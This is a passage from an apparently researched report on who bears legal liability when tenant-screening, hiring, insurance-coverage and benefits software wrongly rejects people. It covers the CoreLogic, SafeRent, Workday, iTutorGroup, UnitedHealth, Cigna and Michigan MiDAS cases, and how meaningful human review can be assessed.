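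The Second Circuit agreed on the law but saw no need to send the case back. The Act makes it unlawful to refuse to rent a home, "or otherwise make unavailable or deny" one, because of race or national origin. The court held that no type of defendant is exempt, since the phrase concerns results. Earlier courts had allowed claims against brokers, insurers and local governments. The court also pointed to a 1988 amendment that protects landlords who refuse people convicted of making or distributing illegal drugs. Congress would not have needed that exception if the Act never covered refusals based on criminal records.

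A vendor's liability therefore depends on whether the plaintiff proves her case, including proximate cause. On proximate cause, the court relied on *Bank of America v. City of Miami* (2017), in which a city sued banks over revenue it said it had lost because of discriminatory lending. The Supreme Court applied the direct-relation requirement and the first-step rule to the Act in that case.

In Arroyo's case, as the Second Circuit saw it, CoreLogic's conduct was supplying the platform. WinnResidential then made a series of choices, and the refusal came at the end of them. The court identified five matters that the landlord controlled, in addition to writing its own screening policies:

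1. how to configure CrimSAFE, including which records counted and for how long;
2. which employees could see the full report;
3. what message accompanied a match and appeared in any refusal letter;
4. whether a match led to action or further investigation, and whether to send a letter;
5. whether to approve the application.

WinnResidential's configuration of CrimSAFE matters more than the other four factors. A landlord that buys a score from a secret formula can still choose who sees it, what staff do next and who gets the apartment. If those powers alone broke the causal link, hardly any vendor could be liable, and the court would have restored the exemption it had just rejected. CrimSAFE was different because WinnResidential had also chosen the criteria. The court noted that the program flagged Mikhail Arroyo's charge only because WinnResidential had configured it to look for such records.

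The first-step rule also fits these facts awkwardly. In the Miami case, the question was whether the city was too far removed from the wrong, since its losses followed from harm to borrowers. Arroyo's son was himself the person refused, but another company's decision came between the vendor and the refusal. Courts have often held someone liable despite a later decision by somebody else, and the Second Circuit accepts that brokers and banks can make housing unavailable. The court did not explain how many of a landlord's choices must intervene before a vendor is no longer liable.

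### The arguments the court rejected

Arroyo argued that it was enough that CrimSAFE made housing harder to get. The court replied that many people's actions have that effect, and that her argument relied on the harm being foreseeable instead of showing the direct relation between conduct and harm that the law requires. She also said CoreLogic could have prevented the discrimination by refusing to report old records or charges that had not led to a conviction. The court answered that federal law lets companies report charges less than seven years old, and that making this information available does not break the Fair Housing Act. Holding a vendor liable for failing to restrict its customers would extend liability far beyond the first step in the chain of causation.

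Her objection to the hidden records failed because WinnResidential had turned off its leasing staff's access to them. CrimSAFE gave every new user full access by default. She had argued that CoreLogic reported a bad result to on-site staff while denying them the details they needed to judge it.

The remaining argument used the "cat's paw" theory, the courts' name for the *Staub* rule on managers who act on the reports of biased subordinates. Arroyo compared CoreLogic to the subordinate and WinnResidential to the manager. The court held that the theory applies when the decision-maker is a "mere conduit" for someone else. CoreLogic had supplied accurate information that WinnResidential had asked for, and had told it to apply its own policies. Even if those policies were discriminatory, they "did not originate with CoreLogic".

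This reasoning is convincing about where the criteria came from, but less so about whether anyone at WinnResidential exercised judgment in April 2016. The property manager announced the refusal without seeing the record. WinnResidential later told the state commission that it did not know the facts behind criminal findings and trusted its vendor's results. Its regional manager testified that he believed CrimSAFE decided who qualified.

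Bryant did not find him credible, because he remembered little about the Arroyos and a more senior executive contradicted him. She also noted that some WinnResidential executives could open the full record. She held that CoreLogic was not responsible when WinnResidential staff ignored its training and their own company's policies. Her findings therefore concern what the landlord was able to do more than what its employees did, whereas Chang's test for hiring software would look at actual behavior.

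Some evidence did suggest a larger role for CoreLogic. In a 2015 proposal it promised that "an accept/decline leasing decision is delivered to your staff". Older forms and training slides used "decline" for a match. Bryant gave more weight to newer material and to the report itself, which could show "decline" for an applicant's credit but showed only "Record(s) Found" for his criminal history. In a summary of a January 2019 meeting, CoreLogic suggested that WinnResidential could "possibly increase" its settings if it was having trouble with crime at its properties. The meeting was nearly three years after the refusal, but the suggestion casts some doubt on Bryant's finding that CoreLogic had no significant input into the look-back periods.

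The court never decided whether the landlord's criteria themselves had an unlawful disparate impact. It also dismissed the claim on behalf of African American applicants without reaching the merits. That claim belonged to the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, because Carmen Arroyo had sued over discrimination against Hispanic applicants. The court found that the center lacked standing, which requires a plaintiff to have suffered a real injury. The center had spent money investigating CoreLogic and revising its training materials, but the Supreme Court held in a 2024 case about abortion medication that an organization cannot create an injury by choosing to spend money opposing a defendant.

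### How the SafeRent Score worked, according to the tenants

In Massachusetts, two Black women with housing vouchers, Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, sued SafeRent in May 2022. A Somerville nonprofit that helps low-income renters joined them. This part of the report relies on their allegations, as Kelley set them out in her July 2023 ruling.

The SafeRent Score ran from 200 to 800. SafeRent calculated it from credit history, bankruptcies, overdue accounts, payment performance and evictions, but did not tell landlords how much each factor counted or exactly where the data came from. The formula ignored housing vouchers, which cover more than 73% of the rent on average, according to Cohen Milstein's *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*.

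A landlord using SafeRent could set only a minimum score and, optionally, a range in which it would accept applicants with conditions. SafeRent compared each applicant's score with those numbers and returned a recommendation. A landlord that set a minimum SafeRent Score of 600 could not tell which debts would put an applicant below it, whereas a landlord using CrimSAFE knew that it was excluding people charged with theft in the past few years.

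Louis's voucher covered about 69% of her rent. When she applied for an apartment at Granada Highlands, Metropolitan Management Group, which managed the complex, refused her because of her tenant-screening score. She offered references from a landlord and an employer, but Metropolitan answered that it did not accept appeals and "cannot override the outcome of the Tenant Screening". She ended up paying $200 a month more for an apartment with fewer amenities in an area with more crime.

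Another landlord, which Douglas did not sue, rejected her after a SafeRent screening that cited her credit and a landlord-tenant court record, but accepted her after she appealed with the help of a housing group. Her account supports the allegation that the score excluded people unfairly, but it also shows that at least one landlord could overrule the score. If Metropolitan could have done the same, its claim that it could not override the result described its own policy rather than a limit of the software.

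### Why Kelley let the main claims proceed

SafeRent argued that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to it because it was not a landlord and had no authority over housing decisions. Kelley answered that the Act prohibits certain conduct, whoever engages in it. She also disagreed that SafeRent had no such authority. SafeRent had advertised its score as a way to "automate human judgment" and controlled the calculation, and landlords allegedly relied on the result. On those allegations, SafeRent determined who was qualified to rent.

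SafeRent also objected that the tenants had no figures on actual refusals by race. The tenants relied instead on national median credit scores, which in October 2021 were 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. Kelley reasoned that if a low credit score makes refusal more likely, and Black and Hispanic applicants are more likely to have one, a policy that relies on credit will exclude them more often. She did not require the tenants to know the exact weights in SafeRent's scoring, because the company kept them secret.

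That inference was enough for a complaint, but it would have needed support at trial. The national figures include people of all incomes, while the proposed racial class consisted only of Black and Hispanic applicants with vouchers. Voucher holders all have low incomes, so the racial gap among them might be smaller than in the whole population, and SafeRent had the scores that could have shown whether it was.

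SafeRent argued that it did not cause the unequal effect because landlords make the final decision. Kelley held that the effect could be traced to the vendor "even if housing providers also play a role". The state discrimination claims also survived because Massachusetts forbids aiding and abetting housing discrimination, and its highest court had applied that rule to people involved in selecting tenants. Kelley dismissed the claims under the state's consumer-protection law because the tenants had not described conduct egregious enough to violate it.

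Metropolitan lost its own motion entirely. It had argued that Louis lacked standing and that national credit data showed nothing about who applied to its buildings. Kelley found that paying a higher rent was enough of an injury to give Louis standing, and she accepted the same inference about credit against the landlord that she had accepted against the vendor.

In January 2023, the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give a court its view of the law in other people's lawsuits. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)* (2023), the department explained what tenants must allege to bring a disparate-impact claim and argued that the Act covers screening companies. Kelley ruled for the tenants on both questions. The department was not a party to the case, so it brought no claims of its own against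 SafeRent and was not part of the later settlement.

In a footnote, Kelley set aside Bryant's verdict of the week before, because it rested on trial evidence about another product.

### What the settlement changed

SafeRent and the tenants signed their agreement in March 2024, and Kelley gave it final approval on November 20. For five years, SafeRent will not give landlords scores, or accept-or-decline recommendations based on them, for the voucher holders the deal protects. Its customers must certify that an applicant has no federal or state voucher before requesting a score, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). Landlords can still get applicants' background information. SafeRent must also train its customers on the limits of its scores for voucher holders, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v.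 SafeRent Solutions, LLC*.

An independent body acceptable to the plaintiffs must validate any replacement score, Fortune (2024) reported. Greater Boston Legal Services (2024), which represented the tenants, said this applies to any new score SafeRent wants to use after the five years, but the Clearinghouse says validation would let SafeRent resume recommendations on voucher holders within that period.

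These terms make SafeRent's service for voucher holders more like CrimSAFE, because the landlord receives records and has to decide what they mean. That removes the part of the product the tenants challenged, but it also moves responsibility toward landlords. If a landlord now refuses a voucher holder over an old hospital bill, SafeRent can say that the landlord chose to count it.

The settlement does not change SafeRent's scoring formula. The company did not agree to give credit for vouchers or to stop counting debts unrelated to rent. Black and Hispanic applicants without vouchers gained nothing from the settlement because the classes did not include them. SafeRent admitted no fault. It said it "continues to believe the SRS Scores comply with all applicable laws" but that litigation was "time-consuming and expensive", according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination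 reaches final settlement*.

The outcome for Metropolitan is less clear. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) names only the tenants and SafeRent as parties in its opening, and Kelley described the deal the same way in the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024). The Clearinghouse, however, reports that the settlement resolved the claims against both companies. The accounts could both be right, because Kelley's preliminary order also protected unnamed "other Released Parties", a group that might include SafeRent's customers. The public accounts don't show that Metropolitan paid anything or that a court found it liable. In both housing cases, then, no court decided whether the landlord had broken the Fair Housing Act.

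### Does control explain the results, or timing?

The table compares the two housing cases with Workday's. The CrimSAFE entries are findings made after a trial, the SafeRent Score entries are allegations, and the Workday entries combine allegations with the company's own account.

| | CoreLogic (CrimSAFE) | SafeRent (SafeRent Score) | Workday (AI screening features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the criteria? | The landlord, using the vendor's categories of offense | The vendor wrote the formula; the landlord set the minimum score | Disputed: Workday says customers configure the features, while the plaintiffs blame Workday's own AI |
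| Who could see them? | The landlord could see its settings; it chose which staff saw the records | The landlord saw the score and its own minimum, but not the weights | Employers saw ratings such as "good" or "low", but could not inspect the model |
| Who could override the result? | The landlord | Disputed: Metropolitan said it could not, but Douglas's landlord reversed a refusal | Employers, according to Workday; the plaintiffs allege that some rejections were automatic |
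| At what stage did the court rule? | After a trial, then on appeal | On motions to dismiss, before a settlement | On motions to dismiss and provisional approval of a collective action |

Who chose the screening criteria seems to explain much of the difference. The vendor whose customer chose the criteria won, while the cases against vendors that had allegedly chosen the criteria themselves continued. But this pattern comes from only three cases, and the vendor with the most convincing evidence of customer control was also the only one to go to trial.

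CoreLogic's own case is a better test, because the product, the landlord and the judge stayed the same from one stage of the suit to the next. Judge Bryant refused to dismiss the suit in 2019, writing that letting a screening company's customers "set impermissible qualification standards with impunity" would subvert the Fair Housing Act. In 2020 CoreLogic sought summary judgment, arguing that its customers set the criteria. Bryant refused again, holding that discrimination can have several causes and that a vendor might be one of them.

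In its brief, the U.S. Department of Justice recounted Bryant's reasons for the 2020 ruling. CrimSAFE let landlords exclude people who had been charged but never convicted. It also limited landlords' choices by grouping offenses together. For example, CoreLogic put some traffic accidents in the same category as vandalism, so a landlord could not screen out vandals without also screening out people who had been in those accidents. CoreLogic conceded that the accidents had nothing to do with being a good tenant.

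The landlord's control over the settings was therefore not enough to end the case early. Before the trial, Bryant had to read the evidence in the tenants' favor, and the two sides still disagreed about whether landlords could see the full records. At trial the tenants had to prove that landlords could not, and she found that they could. If CoreLogic had settled in 2021, the two housing cases would have looked much alike, because in each the vendor would have lost its early motions and then paid.

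SafeRent's defeat in July 2023 came before trial, so it is weak evidence of who would have won one. Control helps explain why CoreLogic won once a judge had weighed the evidence. The amount at stake probably also influenced the decision to settle. One family and one nonprofit had sued in Connecticut, while the proposed classes in Massachusetts covered voucher holders across the state. SafeRent settled there even though it had just won the Connecticut trial and the appeal was still undecided.

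A trial over the SafeRent Score could have gone either way. SafeRent would have stressed that landlords set the minimum score and made the final decision, and that Douglas's landlord had changed its mind. The tenants would have shown that the disputed criterion, unrelated debt, came from SafeRent and that landlords could neither see its weight nor remove it. Under a strict reading of the first-step rule, the landlord's refusal would have come between the score and the harm. The Second Circuit's answer to the cat's paw argument helps the tenants more, because it depended on the policies coming from the landlord. None of this reasoning would have bound Kelley in Massachusetts.

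The comparison with Workday is looser because the law is different. The claims against Workday rest on the theory that it acted as the employers' legal agent, while CoreLogic's contract with WinnResidential ruled out an agency relationship and Bryant found none. But the factual dispute is similar. Workday resembles CoreLogic if its customers configure as much as it says, and SafeRent if the criteria come from its own model, as the plaintiffs say.

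Since February 2026, tenants in the states the Second Circuit covers may lose as early as a motion to dismiss if they admit that the landlord chose every relevant criterion. Arroyo survived such a motion in 2019. A stronger complaint would identify a feature of the tool that the landlord could not change and show that it caused the refusal. CrimSAFE's grouping of traffic accidents with vandalism might qualify, but it did not help Arroyo, whose son's record was for theft.

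## What do employers, landlords and insurers answer for when they rely on a tool?

CoreLogic avoided liability for Mikhail Arroyo's rejection largely because the landlord, WinnResidential, had made the choices that led to it. When a court traces a rejection to the company that used the tool, that company has to defend it, and the fact that another company built the tool is little defense. Discrimination laws put their duties on whoever turns the applicant away. Title VII, for example, makes an employer liable if it "uses" an employment practice that causes a disparate impact, and this covers tests it bought as well as tests it wrote.

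A contract with the vendor does not change a company's responsibility to an applicant, because the applicant never agreed to the contract. The U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut found that WinnResidential, in its agreement with CoreLogic, had accepted sole responsibility for using consumer reports lawfully. If the agreement had put that responsibility on CoreLogic, Arroyo's mother could still have filed a complaint against the landlord.

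Intentional discrimination is hard to prove against a deployer that doesn't know how its tool works. But in a disparate-impact case under Title VII, the employer has to justify the practice as related to the job and necessary to the business, and it will struggle to do so if it cannot say what its tool measures.

### How a landlord and its vendor blamed each other

WinnResidential's refusal letter to the Arroyos, which never reached them, said that the decision was based on information from CoreLogic, and that CoreLogic had not made the decision and could not explain it. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires this kind of notice so that applicants know whose report counted against them and can check it. But the notice gives applicants only the reporting company's phone number, and that company cannot tell them why they were refused.

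Carmen Arroyo complained to Connecticut's human rights commission in February 2017. She asked for a reasonable accommodation, an exception to the landlord's usual rules because of her son's disability. WinnResidential replied that it was "not privy to the exact details" of each refusal, that it trusted the results it paid for, and that applicants could ask CoreLogic for more information. CoreLogic had told its customers that the criteria were their responsibility. The Second Circuit recounts that when Arroyo asked CoreLogic, its staff wanted a power of attorney, which her son could no longer grant because of his injury. The court certificate she had sent lacked a visible seal.

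The trial evidence contradicts much of WinnResidential's reply. Its senior managers could open the full criminal records, and its executives met CoreLogic every quarter to go over the screening data. The company also reversed its decision without CoreLogic's help, soon after the commission's hearing and two months after Arroyo learned that the theft charge was gone. This timing suggests that the hearing had more effect than the news about the charge.

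Each company could blame the other partly because they were never defendants in the same case. Arroyo's state complaint named the landlord and the building, and WinnResidential blamed CoreLogic. Her federal suit named only CoreLogic, which blamed WinnResidential's choices. By then WinnResidential had settled and had no reason to defend them. Suing both companies together, as Mary Louis did in the SafeRent case, makes it harder to shift blame because each defendant has an incentive to produce evidence about the other.

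### An age limit written into the software

iTutorGroup, a tutoring business, had no vendor to blame. Its three companies hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. In a suit that the EEOC (2022) announced that May, the agency alleged that the group had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older.

One applicant uncovered the rule by applying twice. She was rejected immediately when she entered her real birth date, then applied again about a day later with a more recent date and otherwise the same information, HR Dive reported. iTutorGroup offered her an interview. The date almost certainly explained the different result. Applicants can rarely test a scoring tool this clearly, because altering one detail may not move the score past the threshold, and they cannot easily change the schools or jobs on a resume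 without lying.

iTutorGroup denied the allegations but agreed in August 2023 to pay $365,000. The money was for about 200 people who had applied in March and April 2020, so equal shares would have come to roughly $1,800 each. As the EEOC (2023) explained, the company had stopped hiring tutors in the United States, and most of the other terms would matter only if it started again. It would then have to invite the rejected applicants to interview, and it could not ask applicants for their birth dates. The EEOC would monitor it for at least five years.

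Lawyers disagree about whether this was an AI case. Greenberg Traurig's *EEOC Secures First Workplace Artificial Intelligence Settlement* treats it as the first of its kind, and quotes the EEOC's chair at the time, Charlotte Burrows, on employers' responsibility when technology automates discrimination. Another law firm, Seyfarth Shaw, points out that the EEOC's complaint did not mention AI and described only a form that collected birth dates and a rule that used them to apply age limits. Seyfarth's description fits the facts better, because a clerk who applied the same limits by hand would have broken the same law. The settlement is therefore a poor guide to whether an employer is liable for a rule it did not choose. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the agency had not brought its own suit over an employer's use of AI even before the 2025 executive order on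 disparate impact.

### An employer that bought its tool

Arshon Harper's suit against Sirius XM, the radio company, comes closer to that situation. Harper, who is African American, applied for about 150 jobs there, and the company turned him down for all but one, according to National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Bias* (2025). Sirius XM screened applicants with software from the vendor iCIMS. Harper alleges that the software learned from past hiring decisions and scored people on details such as schools, zip codes and work histories, which can stand in for race.

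Harper sued the employer and left the vendor out, the reverse of Derek Mobley's choice. He does not have to argue that the defendant was an employer's agent, since Sirius XM is plainly an employer. He also does not have to show that software at 100 different companies shared some component, because one company received all his applications. That company should also have records of its other applicants, whereas Mobley's lawyers could not make Workday collect such records from its customers. But a win would change hiring at only one employer, and Harper's run of rejections, like Mobley's, is weak evidence about the software.

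Harper brings a disparate-impact claim under Title VII and alleges intentional discrimination, partly under Section 1981, a post-Civil War law that bars racial discrimination in contracts. No court has ruled on either claim. Harper filed the complaint himself in August 2025, and lawyers joined him that autumn. In January 2026, Sirius XM asked for judgment on the pleadings, which resembles a motion to dismiss but comes after the defendant has answered the complaint. Harper's lawyers responded with iCIMS's product documents, including one on New York City's law on automated hiring tools, according to the docket on PacerMonitor (2025). Both sides finished their written arguments on March 12. The case was still at an early stage in August 2026, when Metz Lewis' *The Monday Coffee Brief* (2026) drew the lesson that employers cannot escape Title VII by outsourcing their screening.

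Current employees have made the same kind of claim. *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) describes a suit by Meta workers who say that AI tools scored their productivity while they were on protected leave and that the company used the scores to choose whom to lay off. In July the judge refused to stop the layoffs but saw "serious questions" in the claims. That ruling did not decide whether Meta is liable.

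### UnitedHealth's promise that clinicians would decide

In November 2023, patients and the estates of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a proposed class action that does not allege discrimination. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers sell as an alternative to the federal Medicare program for older and disabled people. Each asked the company to cover post-acute care, such as a stay in a skilled nursing facility after a serious illness, and the company eventually refused. Insurers assess this care before or during treatment, so a refusal can end it unless the patient pays.

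The complaint against UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how much care a patient will need by comparing them with similar patients. The plaintiffs allege that the companies used the estimate in place of doctors' judgment and threatened to fire employees who departed from it. They also allege that patients who appeal a refusal win more than 90% of the time. Even if that is right, the share of all refusals that were wrong could be lower, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The plaintiffs also say that UnitedHealth pays some claims late in the process to prevent a final ruling, which would raise the figure too.

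In 2024 UnitedHealth denied using the nH Predict tool at all, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *The Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). In later filings, it said it began using the tool in July 2019 but disputed that the tool makes coverage decisions.

Judge John Tunheim ruled on the company's motion to dismiss on February 13, 2025. The first obstacle was that patients normally have to complete Medicare's four-level appeals process before they can sue, and none of the plaintiffs had. Tunheim excused them because, on their allegations, nobody could complete it. Patients who won an appeal would soon receive another refusal, and the company would pay the few claims that got near the end. Waiting could also cause harm that later payment would not repair, since people who went without care had allegedly become sicker or died.

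The second obstacle was preemption, the rule that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Tunheim permanently dismissed five of the plaintiffs' seven state-law claims. A claim of insurance bad faith, for example, would have required him to decide whether a refusal was reasonable, or whether it was reasonable to use nH Predict to reach it, but federal Medicare rules already govern what plans cover and how they decide. Three claims under Oregon, Minnesota and California statutes failed for a similar reason.

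The two claims that survived were breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith, which bars a party from undermining a contract it has signed. Both rest on a statement in UnitedHealth's insurance documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" on members' care. The documents did not mention AI. To decide the claims, a court only has to compare what the company promised with what it did, and Tunheim concluded that this does not intrude on the Medicare rules.

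The allegation is therefore that UnitedHealth let software make decisions it had promised people would make. If it did, it broke that promise even when nH Predict's estimate was right. UnitedHealth would not have broken this particular promise if a doctor had read the file carefully and refused care that the patient badly needed. Accuracy may still affect damages, because UnitedHealth could argue that a patient lost nothing if a doctor would have refused the care anyway.

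The wording covers "staff" as well as physicians, so UnitedHealth might satisfy it if a nurse reviewed a file and reached a decision without a doctor. The plaintiffs would then have to show that the nurse only passed on the software's estimate. An insurer could avoid this kind of claim in future by telling its members that software helps to make decisions. Federal rules would still require it to consider each patient's medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes, but patients could not enforce those rules through state-law claims like the five that Tunheim dismissed.

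### What UnitedHealth has to hand over

UnitedHealth next proposed limiting the first exchange of evidence to whether it had used nH Predict "in place of physician medical directors" to refuse nursing care to the named plaintiffs. It would then have asked for summary judgment before anyone examined the other customers' cases. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused in September 2025, reasoning that if the company lost that motion, the parties would have to go through the whole process twice.

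On March 9, 2026, Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs in *The Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026) documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce documents on its policies and training for skilled nursing claims since 2017, so that the plaintiffs can compare its practice before and after it adopted the program. The order also covers documents on the savings UnitedHealth expected when it bought naviHealth and on the work of its internal AI Review Board.

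The order also requires UnitedHealth to produce documents on the performance reviews, pay and discipline of the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations. The company must name the medical directors and coordinators who helped decide to end coverage for 300 members of the proposed class. It had offered to name only those who handled the named plaintiffs' claims, saying that thousands of people would be involved across the class.

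Elkins did not require disclosure of the program's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines, although ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* suggests that courts may order insurers to disclose how such tools work. The limit follows from the claims that survived, for which the plaintiffs need to know what the employees did with the program's output. They would need to examine the program itself if they were arguing that it was inaccurate.

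Elkins cited a Senate investigation from October 2024 to explain why older documents mattered. It found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and its nH Predict program in 2019. UnitedHealth started using the company and the program together, so the increase could have come from new managers, new targets or the software. Internal documents from before and after the change are the best chance of separating these causes.

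In May 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026, to ask for class certification. Motions for summary judgment are due by July 29, 2027, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. Until then, the claim that nH Predict replaced clinicians remains an allegation.

### Cigna's doctors and the 1.2-second review

Cigna, another large insurer, faces a related complaint, but its doctors did sign the refusals. The investigative newsroom ProPublica reported in March 2023 on a Cigna system called PxDx, which flags claims where the insurer does not accept the procedure for the patient's diagnosis. Cigna's doctors could then sign the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Patients began filing proposed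 class actions in summer 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of one proceed.

Cigna responds that PxDx is a simple sorting tool for common, low-cost procedures, not AI. It also says the check takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. The Cigna and UnitedHealth cases do differ in their effect on patients, since a Cigna patient gets an unexpected bill while a UnitedHealth patient might have to leave a nursing home. Most of the law on Medicare appeals and preemption also does not apply to Cigna's private plans.

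Both groups of patients say that their insurer sold them a clinician's judgment and supplied something else. The Cigna patients have to persuade a court that a doctor's signature did not amount to a decision, but they do not have to prove that a doctor was missing. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals come to 100 hours. Even two minutes on each file would have taken the doctors 10,000 hours.

Speed alone does not show that a denial was improper. If doctors decided in advance, for good medical reasons, that a particular test is never appropriate for a particular diagnosis, another doctor could apply that rule quickly and correctly, because the medical judgment was already made. Cigna would then have to defend the rule and show that no patient's file could have contained a reason to depart from it. If some files could have contained one, a doctor had to open them to check.

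### When a human reviewer is a defense

When a person reviews a tool's results, the vendor may be able to argue that this outsider's decision separates its product from the harm. That argument is harder for a deployer to make, because the reviewer usually works for the deployer, which makes the deployer responsible for the decision. CoreLogic benefited because WinnResidential could have checked Arroyo's record. WinnResidential could hardly have used the same fact in its own defense, since it had stopped its property manager from looking.

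Human review can still help a deployer. It may be what the deployer owed, as in the UnitedHealth case, where evidence that clinicians made the decisions would defeat the surviving claims. It may also show that a flaw in the tool did not affect the result. An employer whose recruiters read every application and ignored the scores has a good defense against a claim that the scores kept people out, but would still have to answer for any bias in the recruiters' own decisions.

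*Staub v. Proctor Hospital*, the Supreme Court case about a manager who acted on a biased subordinate's reports, gives the clearest account of when an employer's own review protects it from liability. The employer avoids liability if its investigation leads to a dismissal for reasons unrelated to the biased report. It can remain liable if the investigator takes that report into account without establishing that the dismissal was entirely justified apart from it. The case concerned a law protecting military reservists, and nobody has settled how far it applies to software. If the same rule applied, a reviewer would have to find a sufficient reason for refusing the person without relying on the score. A reviewer who saw "low match", glanced at the resume and agreed would not meet that standard.

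To check a tool's output, a reviewer needs to see the underlying file and be free to disagree with the tool. WinnResidential's property manager could not open the record. UnitedHealth's employees allegedly could read the medical files but risked their jobs if they departed from the tool's estimate. According to the patients, Cigna's doctors had both access and authority but did not use them. All three arrangements would have satisfied a policy that requires only "human approval".

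System logs are the most direct record of what happened in practice. They may show whether a reviewer opened the file, for how long, and whether the recommendation was already on the screen. Review times are easy to measure but need a comparison, such as how long the same reviewer spends on a file without a recommendation. If the two times are similar, the reviewer is probably reading the file, but if the recommendation cuts the time from ten minutes to ten seconds, it has probably replaced most of the reviewer's work.

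Override rates, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, are easy to misread. If reviewers overturn one in 100 refusals that a tool recommends, they may be accepting its recommendations with little scrutiny, or the tool may nearly always be right. The deployer could find out by giving a sample of the same files to qualified reviewers who cannot see the recommendations. If these reviewers would approve 20 of every 100, the original reviewers were following the tool. Appeals are a rougher check because the results depend on who chooses to appeal.

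A low override rate looks worse if managers set targets for agreeing with the tool, or if reviewers who often disagreed lost bonuses. The documents on pay and discipline therefore matter in the UnitedHealth case. The names of the reviewers for 300 members may help the plaintiffs more than the source code would have, because their lawyers can question those reviewers under oath about which files they opened and what would have happened if they had disagreed with nH Predict.

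## Who answers when a government benefits system wrongly accuses or cuts off people?

A state agency that wrongly takes away a benefit is usually harder to sue for money than a landlord or an insurer. American states have sovereign immunity, which bars most damages claims against them in federal court. But unlike a private insurer, a state must give people notice and a chance to be heard before it takes their property, under the Due Process Clause of the US Constitution. The Supreme Court applied that rule to welfare payments in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), and most American suits over benefits software depend on it.

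Michigan's unemployment system produced three such suits, each with different defendants and a different result.

### How an unanswered questionnaire became a fraud finding

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. Carr reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the recession had left the agency $3.8 billion in debt to the federal government, and that the state's auditors thought it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. The agency wanted software that would find fraud and collect the money with as little staff time as possible.

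Judge David Lawson described how MiDAS worked in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The program followed "logic trees", which are fixed sequences of if-then rules, and was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It compared what employers reported with what claimants had told the agency, and if the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who had agreed to electronic messages had 10 days to reply, and people who used paper had 14. If a claimant didn't reply in time, the rules required a finding that the claimant had knowingly lied to get benefits.

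Replying did not always protect a claimant, because some of the multiple-choice answers triggered a fraud finding even if she also indicated that she had not given false information on purpose. Fraud depends on intent, which MiDAS could not assess.

Part of the problem was a method called income spreading. *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, a 2018 decision of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, described it from the plaintiffs' allegations. MiDAS averaged a person's earnings over a three-month quarter and assigned the average to every week. If a cook earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and was then laid off for eight, MiDAS would record $500 for each of the 13 weeks, and the cook's truthful reports of no income would look false. One plaintiff, Khadija Cole, said this had happened to her. The agency's notice listed her earnings as exactly $733.45 for each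 of 13 weeks.

Many people also never saw the questionnaire. The program searched claims up to six years old, so messages went to online accounts that people had stopped using and to homes they had left. The new form did not warn them that failing to respond would count as fraud, although the agency's earlier form had.

The penalty for fraud was two to four times the overpayment, depending on whether the overpayment reached $500, in addition to repayment and interest. Patti Jo Cahoo received benefits in the first half of 2013. Her former employer claimed that she had quit, and in May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case, which caused MiDAS to post a questionnaire to her online account. She did not answer, and a year later the agency found that she had committed fraud and billed her for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS demanded payment,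 then had the state and federal governments divert claimants' tax refunds. Finally, the agency could take part of their wages.

Human involvement made little difference to these findings because staff applied the same logic trees as the software. The contractors that had worked on MiDAS argued that agency examiners, not the software, had decided most of the plaintiffs' cases. Lawson answered that the rules compelled the result either way. The logs also gave reason to doubt the contractors' argument. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings against Kristen Mendyk, but changes in her file were labeled as automatic processing. Those changes took seconds and were made between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

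### What the published counts measure

The agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015. The state has acknowledged that MiDAS accused about 40,000 people of fraud, according to the Detroit Free Press' *Court OKs $20M settlement in unemployment false fraud suit* (2023). Some of them may have committed fraud, although later accounts often give the figure as the number wrongly accused.

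The best-known error rate, 93%, comes from a review of 22,427 findings that MiDAS had made automatically, nearly 21,000 of which were wrong. The plaintiffs credited the review to the state's Auditor General, while Bridge Michigan attributed it to the agency itself. Other accounts apply the rate to larger groups than the one reviewed. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) applies it to more than 50,000 potential cases, and Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* applies it to 60,000 findings.

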